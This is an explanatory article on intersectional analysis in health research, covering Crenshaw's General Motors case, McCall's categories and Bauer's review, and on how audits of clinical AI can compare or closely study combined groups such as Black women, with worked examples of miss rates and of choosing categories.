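# Intersectional analysis in quantitative health research and in audits of clinical AI

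## What intersectionality claims and what an AI audit measures

Intersectionality is a framework for studying inequality that grew out of Black feminist thought in the United States. Its premise is that race, gender, class and other social positions jointly shape people's lives, so a researcher who studies them one at a time can miss what happens to people who hold several at once. Quantitative researchers adopted the framework late. *Intersectionality in quantitative research* (Bauer, Churchill and colleagues, 2021) found 707 peer-reviewed articles that used the framework quantitatively, none published before 2001 and 94% published in 2010 or later. About four in ten of the applied studies dealt with health.

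Medical software can have the same problem. A program that detects disease in X-rays may do well on average, and equally well for women and men, but still do badly for older Black women. An audit checks for such failures. Older Black women are a *combined group*, meaning a group defined by two or more social categories. An analysis that compares only women with men, or only Black patients with white patients, is a *single-axis analysis*.

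### The General Motors case

In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the word "intersectionality" and built her argument on employment lawsuits. The best known is *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women sued the company over layoffs at its St. Louis plant. According to the Eighth Circuit's ruling on appeal, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970. It hired 6 more in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. A recession followed, and in January 1974 the company laid workers off by seniority, last hired first. The workforce fell by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378. The company laid off every Black woman in production but kept the janitor.

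The women argued that the seniority rule carried the company's past discrimination forward. The trial judge would hear a claim of race discrimination or a claim of sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". The judge reasoned that General Motors had hired women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so the seniority system did not perpetuate an earlier exclusion of women. The women hired in those years were white. The judge considered the race claim viable but wanted to fold it into another suit already pending against the company, and dismissed it when that proved impossible. The race claim therefore did not fail on its merits, though short retellings of the case can suggest it did. The appeal judges upheld part of the outcome, reversed part, and wrote that they did not entirely share the trial judge's reasoning.

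Crenshaw concluded that this way of handling claims protects Black women only as far as their experience matches that of white women or Black men. She also cited one court that had reasoned differently and accepted a Black woman's combined claim.

In her second case, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, the court made the opposite error. Because Moore had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, the judges would not let her represent all women at the company. She therefore had to prove her case with figures on Black women alone, who held at most 2.2% of the first-level supervisory jobs. The judges noted that two promotions would have brought Black women up to their expected share, and decided that this gap was too small to infer discrimination. Dividing a patient database by race, sex and age at once can likewise leave groups too small to support conclusions.

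Crenshaw saw that the two complaints might look inconsistent, since one court had treated Black women as no different from other women and the other had treated them as too different. She answered by comparing discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where an accident can come from one direction or from several at once. She wrote that Black women sometimes experience discrimination much as white women do and sometimes much as Black men do. Often they experience the combined effect of both, and sometimes they experience discrimination directed at Black women in particular, which is not a sum of the other two.

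### Power, categories and sums

Crenshaw's cases concern what judges were able to see, while the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins has concentrated on what produces the pattern. The extract *Black Feminist Thought in the Matrix of Domination* (Collins, 1990) uses the term "matrix of domination" for the way racism, sexism, capitalism and other systems of oppression together organise power in a society. *The Difference That Power Makes* (Collins, 2017) divides power into four domains. In medicine, one might look for structural power in who has insurance, disciplinary power in the rules that decide who gets a referral, cultural power in beliefs about which patients exaggerate their pain, and interpersonal power in how a doctor treats a patient.

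Collins holds that racial, class and gender domination in the United States cannot stand in for domination in Brazil, even though the two countries share a history of slavery. A finding about Black women in Boston is therefore weak evidence about Black women in São Paulo. Collins also objects to writing "race" to mean racism, because the shorthand leaves power abstract and omits how particular combinations of oppression affect people. Combining blood type with handedness would not make an analysis intersectional, because neither category has a clear tie to social power. Milder forms of this mistake are common, and Bauer and colleagues found that about one in six applied studies included at least one category without such a tie.

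In *The Complexity of Intersectionality* (2005), the sociologist Leslie McCall sorted the field by views on how researchers should treat the categories.

- *Anticategorical* work takes the categories apart. Its practitioners regard "woman" or "Black" as simplifying fictions that help to produce the inequality they describe.
- *Intracategorical* work stays inside one combined group, usually a neglected one, and studies the variety of experience within it. McCall places the founding writings on intersectionality here.
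- *Intercategorical* work adopts the existing categories provisionally, flaws included, and compares outcomes across many combined groups.

An audit of a medical model is nearly always intercategorical, though quantitative studies as a whole fit the scheme less neatly. The drawback of the approach is that groups multiply. Two genders, three classes and two racial groups already make twelve. McCall's own research on wages in American cities in 1989 shows how dividing people into more groups can reveal differences that a single figure for the gender gap would hide. Detroit had a wider wage gap between men and women than the average for urban areas, and Dallas had a narrower one. But when she split workers by education, the gap in Dallas was wider than average among college graduates and narrower among everyone else, and the reverse was true in Detroit.

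In *When Multiplication Doesn't Equal Quick Addition* (2007), the political scientist Ange-Marie Hancock pointed out that many researchers consider race and gender together without doing intersectional research. In what she calls the multiple approach, the researcher decides beforehand how the categories relate, whereas in the intersectional approach that relation is an open empirical question. Researchers who decide beforehand most often assume that disadvantages add up, so that Black women bear the disadvantage of being Black plus the disadvantage of being a woman.

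American wage figures reproduced by Gasdaglis and Madva in *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal* show that race and gender gaps do not simply add up. In 2013, white women earned 78% of what white men earned, and Black men earned 75.1%. Subtracting both shortfalls (22 and 24.9 points) from 100 gives a prediction of 53.1% for Black women, but they earned 64%. The prediction is too low because the gender gap was 22 points among white workers and only about 11 among Black workers. Gasdaglis and Madva attribute much of this difference to white married mothers in comfortable circumstances, who do less paid work than other married women.

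### Why the theory makes no forecast

People often use "double jeopardy" for both the idea that the group with the most disadvantages comes out worst and the idea that its disadvantage exceeds the sum of the parts. The wage figures support only the first. Black women earned less than both white women and Black men, but their disadvantage was 11 points smaller than the sum of the disadvantages associated with race and gender.

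Neither is part of the theory. Bauer and colleagues write that intersectionality "structures the question, rather than hypothesizing the answer", and there is good evidence that the answer varies. Gasdaglis and Madva describe an experiment by Pedulla in which participants read an application for a job as an assistant manager in a shop and recommended a starting salary. The applicant's name suggested that he was white or Black, and a line about student activities suggested that he was straight or gay. Participants recommended a higher salary for the straight white man than for the straight Black man or the gay white man, but not a higher one than for the gay Black man. In research on leadership, white women and Black men were penalized for a domineering style and Black women in some settings were not, although Black women were penalized for seeming too gentle. *Methods of intersectional research*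 (Misra, Curington and Green, 2020) illustrates the general point by noting that a wealthy, married Black lesbian may in some contexts hold more privilege than a poor, single, straight Black man.

The double-jeopardy reading has a basis in Crenshaw's own writing. She wrote that the intersectional experience "is greater than the sum of racism and sexism", and a reader who stopped at that sentence could fairly take it as a prediction. The traffic passage is harder to read that way, because it allows that harm may come from only one direction.

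Intersectionality makes no predictions, so no data can refute it. Gasdaglis and Madva accept this weakness and argue that intersectionality is a guiding principle rather than a hypothesis, one that tells researchers to keep checking whether their categories alter each other's meaning. They reason that if every group is an intersection of further groups, then "Black women" divides by class, each of those groups divides again by age, and no level is the true one. The judge in *DeGraffenreid* had the same worry about this regress and gave it as a reason for refusing to start subdividing groups. The regress is less of a problem for a principle of method, since a researcher can stop wherever further division would add nothing useful.

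Data can refute a specific claim, such as the claim that a given program misses more disease in Black women than in anyone else. They can also show that broad groups were enough. McCall explicitly allows that finer comparisons may reveal nothing new, and an auditor who finds no difference between combined groups has not disproved the theory or done the work wrongly.

### What an audit measures

Clinical AI is software that learns from medical data and helps with decisions about patients. Three kinds matter most here. A risk score uses a patient's record to estimate the probability of an event, such as a dangerous infection within the next day. An image reader looks for disease in X-rays, retinal scans or photographs of skin. A language model processes text to answer patients' questions, summarise notes or suggest a diagnosis.

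An auditor runs a risk score or an image reader on patients whose true condition doctors have already established, and counts its mistakes. An image reader may flag patients directly, but with a risk score the hospital first has to set a threshold, such as 20%, above which it treats a patient as flagged. The table uses an invented clinic with 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

| Measure | Question | Example |
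|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate | Of the people who have the condition, what share does the model miss? | 20 missed of 100 sick patients: 20% |
| False-positive rate | Of the people without the condition, what share does the model flag? | 90 flagged of 900 healthy patients: 10% |
| Calibration | Do predicted risks agree with the rates at which the outcome occurs? | Of 50 patients given a risk of 30%, 15 have the disease: good agreement |

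The measures in the table correspond to different harms. A false negative can delay treatment, and a false positive can lead to a needless biopsy and worry. Poor calibration misleads a doctor who weighs the predicted probability against the risks of a drug. These measures apply to language models only when their answers can be reduced to a flag or a probability. Free-form advice requires other methods.

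Auditors calculate each measure the same way within a group. For example, the false-negative rate for Black women is the number of sick Black women the model misses divided by the total number of sick Black women. The *performance gap* is the difference between groups, often the highest rate minus the lowest.

A performance gap describes a model's output on a set of patients, which is much narrower than what Collins means by domination. It does not show whether the hospital under-tested these patients for years, whether the training images left them out, or whether the disease looks different in them. The audit and the theory share the premise that good results by race and good results by gender do not guarantee good results for everyone.

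### An example with four groups

Suppose a model screens for a disease, and the test data contain 100 sick patients from each of four groups. The model misses 40 of the Black women, 10 of the Black men, 10 of the white women and 40 of the white men.

| False-negative rate | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| White patients | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Both | 25% | 25% | 25% |

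An auditor who checks by gender finds 50 missed among 200 women and 50 among 200 men. The check by race also finds 50 missed among 200 in each racial group. Both checks pass with a gap of zero, although miss rates in the combined groups differ by up to 30 percentage points. Combining the two single-axis results doesn't reveal this difference, because they predict a miss rate of 25% in every combined group, which is wrong for all four.

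The example includes white men because an auditor who took intersectionality to mean "look at the most marginalised group" would check Black women, find the failure, and miss the 40 white men. Crenshaw noted a legal parallel in a footnote. A white man who alleges reverse discrimination cannot prove it by race alone if white women do well, or by sex alone if Black men do well, so his claim combines race and sex just as DeGraffenreid's did. She had found no court that rejected a white man's claim for combining them.

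Errors rarely cancel this perfectly in practice. It is more likely that one of the four groups is badly served. Suppose the groups are equal in size and the model misses 40% of cases among Black women and 10% among everyone else. The single-axis miss rates are then 25% for women and 10% for men, and 25% for Black patients and 10% for white patients. Single-axis checks would detect these disparities, but they would understate the miss rate for Black women and wrongly suggest that white women and Black men are also badly served.

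Holman and Walker (2020), in *Understanding unequal ageing*, describe how Schulman and colleagues studied referrals for cardiac catheterisation, a procedure in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart. Schulman and colleagues estimated one effect for gender and one for race, with no term for the combination, and concluded that doctors referred women and Black patients less often. When the model included the combination, Black women were the only group with lower odds of referral.

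Unequal group sizes can even reverse the apparent disparity. If the data in the table included only 20 sick Black women and the model again missed 40% of them, or 8, the miss rate for women would be 18 of 120, or 15%, against 25% for men. The rate for Black patients would also be 15%, against 25% for white patients. Checked by sex or by race alone, the model would appear to favour women and Black patients, even though it missed two in five Black women. An auditor who looked at Black women separately would have only eight missed patients to go on, and Moore lost because of the same shortage of cases.

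## Deciding whether to compare groups or to study one group closely

Eight missed patients are too few to give a reliable miss rate, but a doctor could read all eight records in an afternoon. Before calculating anything, the auditor chooses whether to compare Black women with other combined groups (the intercategorical approach) or to find out which Black women the model fails, and how (the intracategorical approach).

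### What goes in and what comes out

McCall distinguishes comparing groups from studying one group closely by how many values of each category the researcher includes. A comparative study includes every value, for example both women and men, every racial group and every class, so it covers advantaged groups as well as disadvantaged ones. In the method she calls "single case intensive", a researcher studies one group defined by a single value from each category, for example Black, female and insured through Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes.

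A comparison gives a rate for each group, which shows where a problem lies and how large it is, but not how people within a group differ. In *Meet the Methods Series* (2021), guidance from the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, the epidemiologist Greta Bauer warns that a single average can stigmatize every member of a group and misdirect the help they get. Bauer and colleagues report that some scholars of intersectionality also worry that documenting inequalities in ever finer detail feeds the belief that groups differ by nature.

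Studying one group closely shows how its members differ from each other and what happens to them. Holman and Walker note that this doesn't require comparing the group with any other. In practice, a comparison often remains in the background. McCall gives the example of research that compares Latina domestic workers with an earlier generation of African American domestic workers. The researcher usually describes the background group much more crudely, treating it as uniform while showing the variety within the studied group. An auditor makes the same lopsided comparison by reading fifty Black women's records and then quoting one published error rate for white women.

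### Measuring a difference and explaining it

Bauer and Scheim (2019), in *Methods for analytic intercategorical intersectionality in quantitative research*, also distinguished descriptive studies, which measure the differences between groups, from analytic studies, which examine what produces them. They argued that quantitative researchers had concentrated on description and neglected the processes that people could change, such as discrimination. A hospital, for example, can change how its staff treat patients of a particular race.

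Their own example used a 2016 online survey of 2,542 people in Canada and the United States. The descriptive part measured how psychological distress differed across combinations of ethnoracial group and sexual or gender minority status. The analytic part used a form of mediation analysis to estimate how much of each difference everyday discrimination might account for.

Bauer and Scheim drew their distinction for comparisons between groups, but it applies equally well within one group. Applying it to both designs gives four kinds of question about a clinical model.

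| | Comparing groups | Studying one group |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Does the miss rate differ between Black women, Black men, white women and white men? | How does the miss rate among Black women vary with age? |
| Analytic | Do late blood tests account for a higher miss rate in Black women? | Why did the model miss these particular Black women? |

Bauer and colleagues hold that a descriptive analysis should not adjust for confounders (other factors that could produce the difference), but that a causal one must. Suppose a model misses more Black women because more of them attend a badly equipped hospital. Adjusting for hospital would shrink or remove the gap in the results, but the patients would still experience it. An analyst who wants to know whether the hospital is responsible has to adjust for it.

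The causes of differences within one group may not explain why that group differs from others. Scheim, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing Intersectional Discrimination Measures for Health Disparities Research*, observe that research on mechanisms has mostly stayed within single groups, and they warn that using its results to explain differences between groups leads to biased conclusions. Suppose every Black woman in a city waits four hours in one emergency department and every white woman waits one hour in another. A study of the Black women alone would find no link between waiting and poor outcomes, because their waiting time does not vary, even if waiting caused the entire gap between the groups. Conversely, age might strongly predict which Black women are served well or badly but explain none of their difference from white women, if both groups have the same mix of ages and age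 affects them equally.

### What researchers have mostly done

The review by Bauer and colleagues is the best evidence on how researchers have handled these choices. The team searched for English-language articles published between 1989 and May 2020 with a form of the word "intersectional" in the title, abstract or keywords. They excluded experiments on how people perceive others and papers that only developed or tested a questionnaire. Of the 707 articles they kept, 681 analysed original data. For about the first eighth of the papers, two reviewers extracted each paper's details and settled disagreements by discussion. The team then moved towards single reviewers with spot checks.

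The review team found that the 681 papers engaged little with intersectional theory. Of these papers, 26.9% did not define or explain intersectionality, and 47% cited none of the 45 papers on intersectional methods that the team had listed. Another problem was that 17.3% used main-effects regression, which adds separate effects for race and gender. Schulman and colleagues used this kind of regression in their misleading analysis of heart referrals.

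For 617 of the papers, a reader could reasonably expect a result for each combined group. Of these, 81.4% used at least one method that could produce such results, but only 57.7% reported them for every group. Readers of the rest cannot check the omitted groups. This would be a serious fault in an audit, because a hospital cannot protect patients if nobody has published the error rate for their group.

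The team had also planned to record which of McCall's approaches each paper took, but gave up because the reviewers could not agree often enough. Some papers were clearly intercategorical, such as a comparison of combined groups across a whole population. Others were clearly intracategorical, such as a study of accumulated trauma among single mothers on income assistance and one of white Christian students' attitudes to white privilege.

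Studies with selected samples were hard to classify. For example, a study of women that compares Black and white, lesbian and straight participants is intercategorical because it compares several combined groups, but it is also intracategorical because it explores variety among women. Few researchers stated which approach they intended, so if such a paper used main-effects regression, the reviewers could not tell whether it was a failed comparison or a deliberate study of one group. McCall had warned that some research would fit two of her approaches or none. The reviewers also could not separate descriptive from analytic studies, since many papers never stated a research question clearly, and some measured racism only to sort people into groups.

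In *A scoping review on the application of intersectionality as an analytical approach*, Abbas, Bullen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 primary care studies. They classed 25 as intercategorical, 10 as intracategorical and 2 as both. Only three of the intracategorical studies were quantitative. Those three had between 110 and 400 participants, and all used regression on two social categories to study access to care. The 16 quantitative intercategorical studies had between 392 and 5.3 million participants.

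In the newer review, one person extracted the data, another verified them, and the whole team settled questions of interpretation in meetings. This procedure gave every paper a label, but a different team might have chosen different labels, so its success does not show that Bauer's team gave up too easily. Abbas and colleagues describe the three quantitative studies of single groups as examining how two identities interact inside a narrow population, which is close to the kind of design that Bauer's reviewers could not classify. The split of 25 to 10 is therefore approximate, but the association between large datasets and comparison, and between interviews and close study, is strong enough to hold even if some papers were misclassified.

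Eight of the 37 studies invoked intersectionality but analysed one identity at a time. An analyst can avoid much of this confusion by writing down, before opening the data, which groups the study concerns, whether it will compare them, and whether it aims to explain anything.

### Recruiting within one group

Researchers who study one group can spend their whole recruitment budget on it. *Exploring gendered racism and the mental health of rural Black women* describes a survey that enrolled 206 Black women in rural Alabama and analysed the 200 who completed the questions on depression and distress. A national survey of several thousand people would include at most a handful of such women. A comparative study can also recruit extra members of small groups, which CIHR advises planning for at the start, but every added group raises the cost.

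To estimate how common something is, a researcher needs a sample that resembles the group, such as one drawn at random from a patient register. Interviewers more often want participants who differ from one another. Scheim and colleagues planned 50 interviews, half in English and half in Spanish, and aimed for participants who differed as much as possible in gender, sexual orientation, race, income, age and country of birth. The same approach works within a combined group, so an interviewer studying Black women's hospital care would want old and young women, insured and uninsured, from more than one hospital.

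Where a study recruits can bias either kind of sample. *Challenges and opportunities in examining and addressing intersectional stigma and health* (Turan, Elafros and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of 203 people with HIV, all on treatment at one clinic in Birmingham, Alabama. The study could not recruit people who had stopped coming to the clinic, and being treated badly is one reason people stop.

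### Questions written for one group

A researcher who studies a single group can ask about things that happen only to its members. The Gendered Racial Microaggressions Scale has 26 items on slights that Black women experience, and respondents report how often each has happened and how stressful it was. *Racism in obstetric care* lists the scale's four parts: assumptions about beauty and sexual objectification, being silenced and marginalised, the stereotype of the strong Black woman, and the stereotype of the angry Black woman. In one item, the respondent reports whether people have told her she is too independent, according to *Testing for Measurement Invariance (MI)*, which covers the scale's use among Black women with HIV.

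Asian American women have their own 22-item scale. *Congruence and discrepancy in Asian American women's perception and stress appraisal* lists its parts as assumed submissiveness, the assumption that all Asian women look alike, sexual fetishism, and neglect or stereotyping in the media. The two groups face nearly opposite stereotypes, one of anger and strength and the other of meekness. A questionnaire general enough to suit both would miss much of what each scale records.

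Bauer and Scheim call such things *differential constructs*, meaning that they either exist only for people in certain combined groups or change meaning from one group to another. The angry Black woman stereotype, for example, has no direct counterpart for white men. The remark about independence could be sent to anyone, but a white man might take it as praise and a Black woman as a familiar complaint.

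Differential constructs limit what an analyst can compare. Among Black women, an analyst can legitimately ask whether those with higher scores are more depressed. But a higher average score among Black women does not show that they face more gendered racism than Asian American women, because the two scales count different events. Entering a zero for white men would also be misleading, because it would mean that a slight never happened, when the question did not apply to them. Bauer and colleagues mention a related idea, "switch intersectionality", for causes that operate only in certain groups. They also note that most intersectional questionnaires suit a single group, while most papers on statistical methods concern comparisons.

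Medicine has many differential constructs, which apply to some groups and not others. *Measurement of Racial Microaggressions During Pregnancy and While Receiving Prenatal Care* tested two versions of a scale of everyday racial slights, one general and one reworded for prenatal care, on 514 Black women who had recently given birth. Both versions gave consistent answers and showed preliminary evidence of validity. Men can complete the general version but not the prenatal one, which asks about the respondent's own care. Similarly, the miss rate of a risk score for bleeding after childbirth can't be calculated among people who have never given birth.

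Researchers who need to compare groups can write more general questions. Questions in the Intersectional Discrimination Index, which Scheim and colleagues set out to test, cover mistreatment "because of who you are" without specifying race, gender or any other reason, so analysts can compare answers across groups defined by combinations of these characteristics. The index still has to be checked in each group. The earlier data included only 50 Black people who belonged to a sexual or gender minority, so the team planned a new English-language survey of 3,000 people, with about 250 for each combination of race, minority status and gender. Leaving out the reason is controversial, and they planned to test whether it matters by giving each of three versions to a third of the sample.

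Researchers can also adapt a scale made for one group to a wider population. *Racism in obstetric care* describes revising the Black women's scale for a racially mixed group of people giving birth, with help from eight community members who included doulas, health workers and obstetricians. The revised scale needs new testing because the evidence for the original came from Black women.

### Analysing variation and combining methods

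An analyst studying one group looks at the spread of results as well as the average, and then at what distinguishes people who do well from those who do badly. Turan and colleagues cite a study of Black women with HIV in Chicago. Among women who perceived a lot of racial discrimination, those who were more aware of systemic oppression and more eager to join others in changing it were more likely to have a healthy count of immune cells and less likely to have detectable virus. An average for all Black women would have hidden this difference. The study found only an association, and the causation could run the other way, since healthier women may have more energy for activism.

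The Birmingham clinic study shows that the harms of different kinds of stigma need not add up within a group either. Its researchers asked the same nine questions once each for discrimination over HIV, race and sexual orientation. Discrimination over HIV was associated with more depression, but the link was weaker among people who also reported discrimination over their sexual orientation. The study does not show why the link weakened, but an interviewer could ask participants about it.

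Turan and colleagues consider a mixture of qualitative and quantitative methods ideal. Interviews can come first and show which combinations are worth testing, so that the analyst runs fewer tests and has more statistical power for those that matter. They can also follow the quantitative analysis, to explain its results. In one project in India, researchers interviewed 42 transgender women and 48 healthcare providers. They found that female providers were more accepting than male ones, and that some providers feared stigma themselves if they treated transgender patients. Clinic attendance data would not have revealed that fear. The researchers used the interviews to design a programme for providers. Only 8.1% of the applied papers in the review by Bauer and colleagues combined qualitative and quantitative methods.

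### Auditing a model within one group

Suppose two hospitals use a risk score to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Auditors collect the records of 200 Black women who developed sepsis and find that the score missed 40 of them, or 20%.

The data include no other group to compare this figure with, so the auditors need a standard. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* argues that fairness should mean a minimum acceptable performance for every group, because equal performance across groups does not guarantee adequate care. Suppose doctors agreed beforehand that the score should miss no more than 25% of cases. The score meets that standard for Black women as a whole, and the auditors then break the misses down by insurance and hospital.

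| Missed cases | Hospital A | Hospital B | Both hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | 9 of 90 (10%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 16 of 110 (15%) |
| Medicaid | 3 of 30 (10%) | 21 of 60 (35%) | 24 of 90 (27%) |
| All | 12 of 120 (10%) | 28 of 80 (35%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

Within each hospital, the score performs equally well for women on Medicaid and other women. It appears to fail women on Medicaid when results are grouped by insurance alone because two-thirds of them are at Hospital B, where the score fails the standard regardless of insurance. Retraining the model on more Medicaid patients would probably be wasted effort. Insurance still belongs in the report, since it may help decide which hospital a woman can use.

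Evidence from real models suggests that gaps in error rates between groups vary by hospital. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models on data from two hospitals. At one, the racial groups with the highest and lowest false-positive rates typically differed by 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other, the typical difference was 6. An audit that pooled the data would have obscured this difference between the hospitals.

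Next the auditors divide the 80 women at Hospital B by age. The score missed 14 of 35 women under 50 (40%) and 14 of 45 older women (31%), a difference that chance could easily produce. It also missed five of the ten women at Hospital B who needed an interpreter. Language is worth checking even in a model that never processes speech. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a search for badly served patients in which the model caught only 37% of cases among people with support devices who needed an interpreter. It caught an even smaller share in several groups that were not defined by interpreter need, so the result does not show that language was the cause.

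Five misses out of ten are too few to settle anything statistically, so the auditors turn to case reviews. Two clinicians read the records of all 80 women at Hospital B without knowing whom the score had flagged. They need the 52 flagged cases as well as the 28 missed ones because a feature that is equally common in both groups can't explain the misses. Suppose they find that blood results reached the record late for 17 of the 28 missed women but only 6 of the 52 flagged ones. The score would then have lacked information it needed, and the hospital should look at its laboratory before anyone changes the model. Suppose also that four of the five missed women who needed an interpreter had no symptoms on record for the first six hours because no interpreter had come. Interviews with these women could establish whether they had tried to report symptoms and, if so, what happened.

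The review includes only women whom doctors diagnosed with sepsis, so it excludes any woman whose sepsis both the score and the doctors missed. To find these women, the reviewers would have to read a sample of records without a sepsis diagnosis. The audit also cannot establish whether Black women fare worse than other patients at Hospital B. Late blood results may affect everyone there, which the reviewers could check only by comparing groups.

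### Published work that comes close

No published audit appears to have followed a clinical AI model through one combined group in this way. Audits that consider combined groups compare them. For example, *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) compared the errors of two prediction models across combinations of race and gender. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* covered only women, but it checked age, deprivation, ethnicity and breast density one at a time.

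*External Validation of a Mammography-Derived AI-Based Risk Model* comes closest to studying a single group. It reports how well two models rank women by their risk of breast cancer, using the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen woman who develops the disease than to one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Among Black women, the AI model scored 0.71, and the Gail model, an older calculator based on questions about a woman's history, scored 0.48. These scores are useful to a doctor choosing between the two models for a Black patient, even without results for white women. But the paper's main comparison is between Black and white women, and a single AUC for all Black women does not show which of them the model ranks badly. There were only 80 cancers among the Black women, so estimates for smaller subgroups would have been unreliable.

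Studies that recruit only one group can include more cases from that group. *Validation of Breast Cancer Risk Models* found no significant difference in performance between Black and white women, but its large population included only 209 cancers among Black women. It cites research on 725 cases from the Black Women's Health Study, in which a standard calculator still underestimated Black women's risk after its developers had updated it for them. Researchers have also built a calculator for Black women alone and validated it in that cohort. *Addition of polygenic risk score to a risk calculator* reports that its AUC was 0.58, so a model designed for one group can still perform poorly in that group. Neither project examined an AI system, but a cohort of that size, if it held the participants' mammograms, would have enough cases to show where an AI that reads mammograms fails among Black women.

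## Choosing the categories and finding data on them

An auditor who compares combined groups must choose which categories to combine, and the number of groups grows quickly with each category added. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and three types of insurance give 2 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 120 combined groups. Adding whether a patient needs an interpreter doubles that to 240. The 120 also leave out broader groups, such as Black women of any age and insurance. Including these by adding an "any" option to each of the original four categories gives 3 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 360 combinations, one of which covers all patients.

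Suppose a hospital has test data on 12,000 patients, of whom 10% have the disease. If patients were spread evenly, each of the 120 groups would hold 100 patients, 10 of them sick. Real groups vary widely in size. If 5% of patients belong to one ethnic group, 10% are in the oldest age band, 20% have Medicaid and half are women, and these traits are unrelated, then only 6 patients have all four. Probably no more than one of them is sick. Statistical methods can help when groups are small, but researchers still need a reason to include each category.

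Some combinations are nearly empty because the categories are correlated. Suppose the three insurance types are private, Medicaid and Medicare (US public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over). Nearly all 80-year-olds have Medicare, but a 30-year-old who has it usually has a long-term disability. Insurance type gives some indication of income among younger adults, but much less among older ones.

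### Which categories to cross

Researchers tend to use the same few categories. In *How to integrate Intersectionality Theory in Quantitative Health Equity Analysis?*, a 2022 report from the Public Health Agency of Canada, Blair, El-Samra and colleagues note the criticism that many studies look only at how sex or gender intersects with race or ethnicity and socioeconomic status. Disability, language and immigration status may matter more for a particular model.

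The psychologist Elizabeth Cole proposed three questions for choosing and using categories: who does the category include, what role does inequality play, and what do groups that seem different have in common? The Scottish Government's *Using intersectionality to understand structural inequality in Scotland* sets out these questions.

The second question is the test of social power. A category passes if the group people belong to affects their access to power and resources in the place under study. Needing an interpreter passes in a hospital that often fails to provide one. Breast density fails, but it belongs in an audit of a model that reads mammograms because dense tissue can hide a tumour. The auditor should report errors by density for safety reasons, but not present density as a form of social inequality. The result can also differ between countries. Type of insurance divides patients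 sharply in the United States, but much less where one public system covers everyone.

Similarities between groups can justify merging them. Spanish-speaking and Vietnamese-speaking patients may face the same obstacle if a hospital has too few interpreters of any kind, so an auditor studying that obstacle can count them together. Merging groups only because each is small is riskier. The Scottish Government calls this the "lumping error" and gives the example of comparing all minority ethnic people with white people. It accepts that small samples sometimes leave no alternative. An auditor who has to merge groups for this reason should at least list them, since good results for the largest group can hide bad results for the rest.

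Before seeing the results, the auditor can write one sentence for each category explaining how it might lead to errors. For a sepsis score, the sentence for language might be that staff record symptoms late when no interpreter is present. If nobody can write such a sentence for a category, it is a good candidate for removal, unless the law protects it.

### What "race" stands for

A single field called "race" can stand for several things, and they don't always agree.

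| Meaning | How to measure it | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The patient chooses from a list | Shared experience, trust in doctors |
| How others see the patient | The patient reports how strangers usually classify them | Discrimination by staff |
| Ancestry | Family origins or a genetic test | Inherited variants that affect disease or drug response |
| Skin tone | A colour chart or a light meter | Photographs of skin, devices that shine light through it |

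How people identify their own race and how others usually classify it can have separate links to health. *Using "Socially Assigned Race" to Probe White Advantages in Health Status* (Jones, Truman and colleagues, 2008) analysed an American survey that recorded both. People whom others classified as white reported better health, even when they did not identify as white. An auditor who suspects that staff treat some patients worse would therefore want to know how staff classify patients, which the patients' own answers may not show.

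Skin tone matters most when data are collected using light. Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, studied the fingertip clip that uses light to estimate oxygen in the blood. Among clip readings of 92% to 96% in their main sample, a blood test showed dangerously low oxygen for 11.7% of those from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. A risk score that uses these readings will carry the same error. The researchers had data on race but not on skin tone. Race is only a rough guide to skin tone, and a dark-skinned patient from southern India, for example, would have been in neither group.

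Dermatology has its own scale, the Fitzpatrick skin type, which sorts people into six groups by how their skin burns and tans. Alluhaibi (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, points out that it was not designed as a general scale of skin tone, and that researchers have questioned whether it gives valid and repeatable results in tests of AI. Alluhaibi also cites a pooled analysis in which dermatology models had an AUC of 0.89 for the three lighter types and 0.82 for the three darker ones. That gap is useful evidence about skin tone, but weaker evidence about Black patients, whose skin tones vary widely.

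Sex raises similar problems. A patient's recorded sex partly stands for muscle mass in a formula for kidney function, but it stands for how the doctor perceives the patient in a study of whether doctors take pain seriously. The auditor should state which meaning the audit relies on, because a transgender woman may belong with other women in the pain study and be hard to place in the kidney formula.

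### What clinical records get wrong

Most audits use data the hospital has already recorded. Registration staff sometimes fill in race from a patient's appearance or surname, and sometimes leave it blank. Polubriaginof, Ryan and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges with quality of race and ethnicity data in observational databases*, found that race or ethnicity was unknown for 25% of 160 million patients in large American databases. At one New York health system with 2.4 million patients, the figure was 57%. When patients there recorded their own details, 86% gave usable information, and 66% gave information that disagreed with the hospital's record. Because so many of the hospital's entries were unknown, the 66% is hard to interpret as a pure rate of misclassification.

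Errors can also be much more common for some groups than for others. *More Accurate Racial and Ethnic Codes for Medicare Administrative Data* (Eicheldinger and Bonito, 2008) compared Medicare's codes with people's own survey answers. The codes identified only 29.5% of those who called themselves Hispanic and 54.7% of those who called themselves Asian or Pacific Islander. Adding a method that used names raised these figures to 76.6% and 79.2%. The codes have changed since then, but the study shows why an auditor should check accuracy for each group separately, since an overall figure depends mostly on the largest group.

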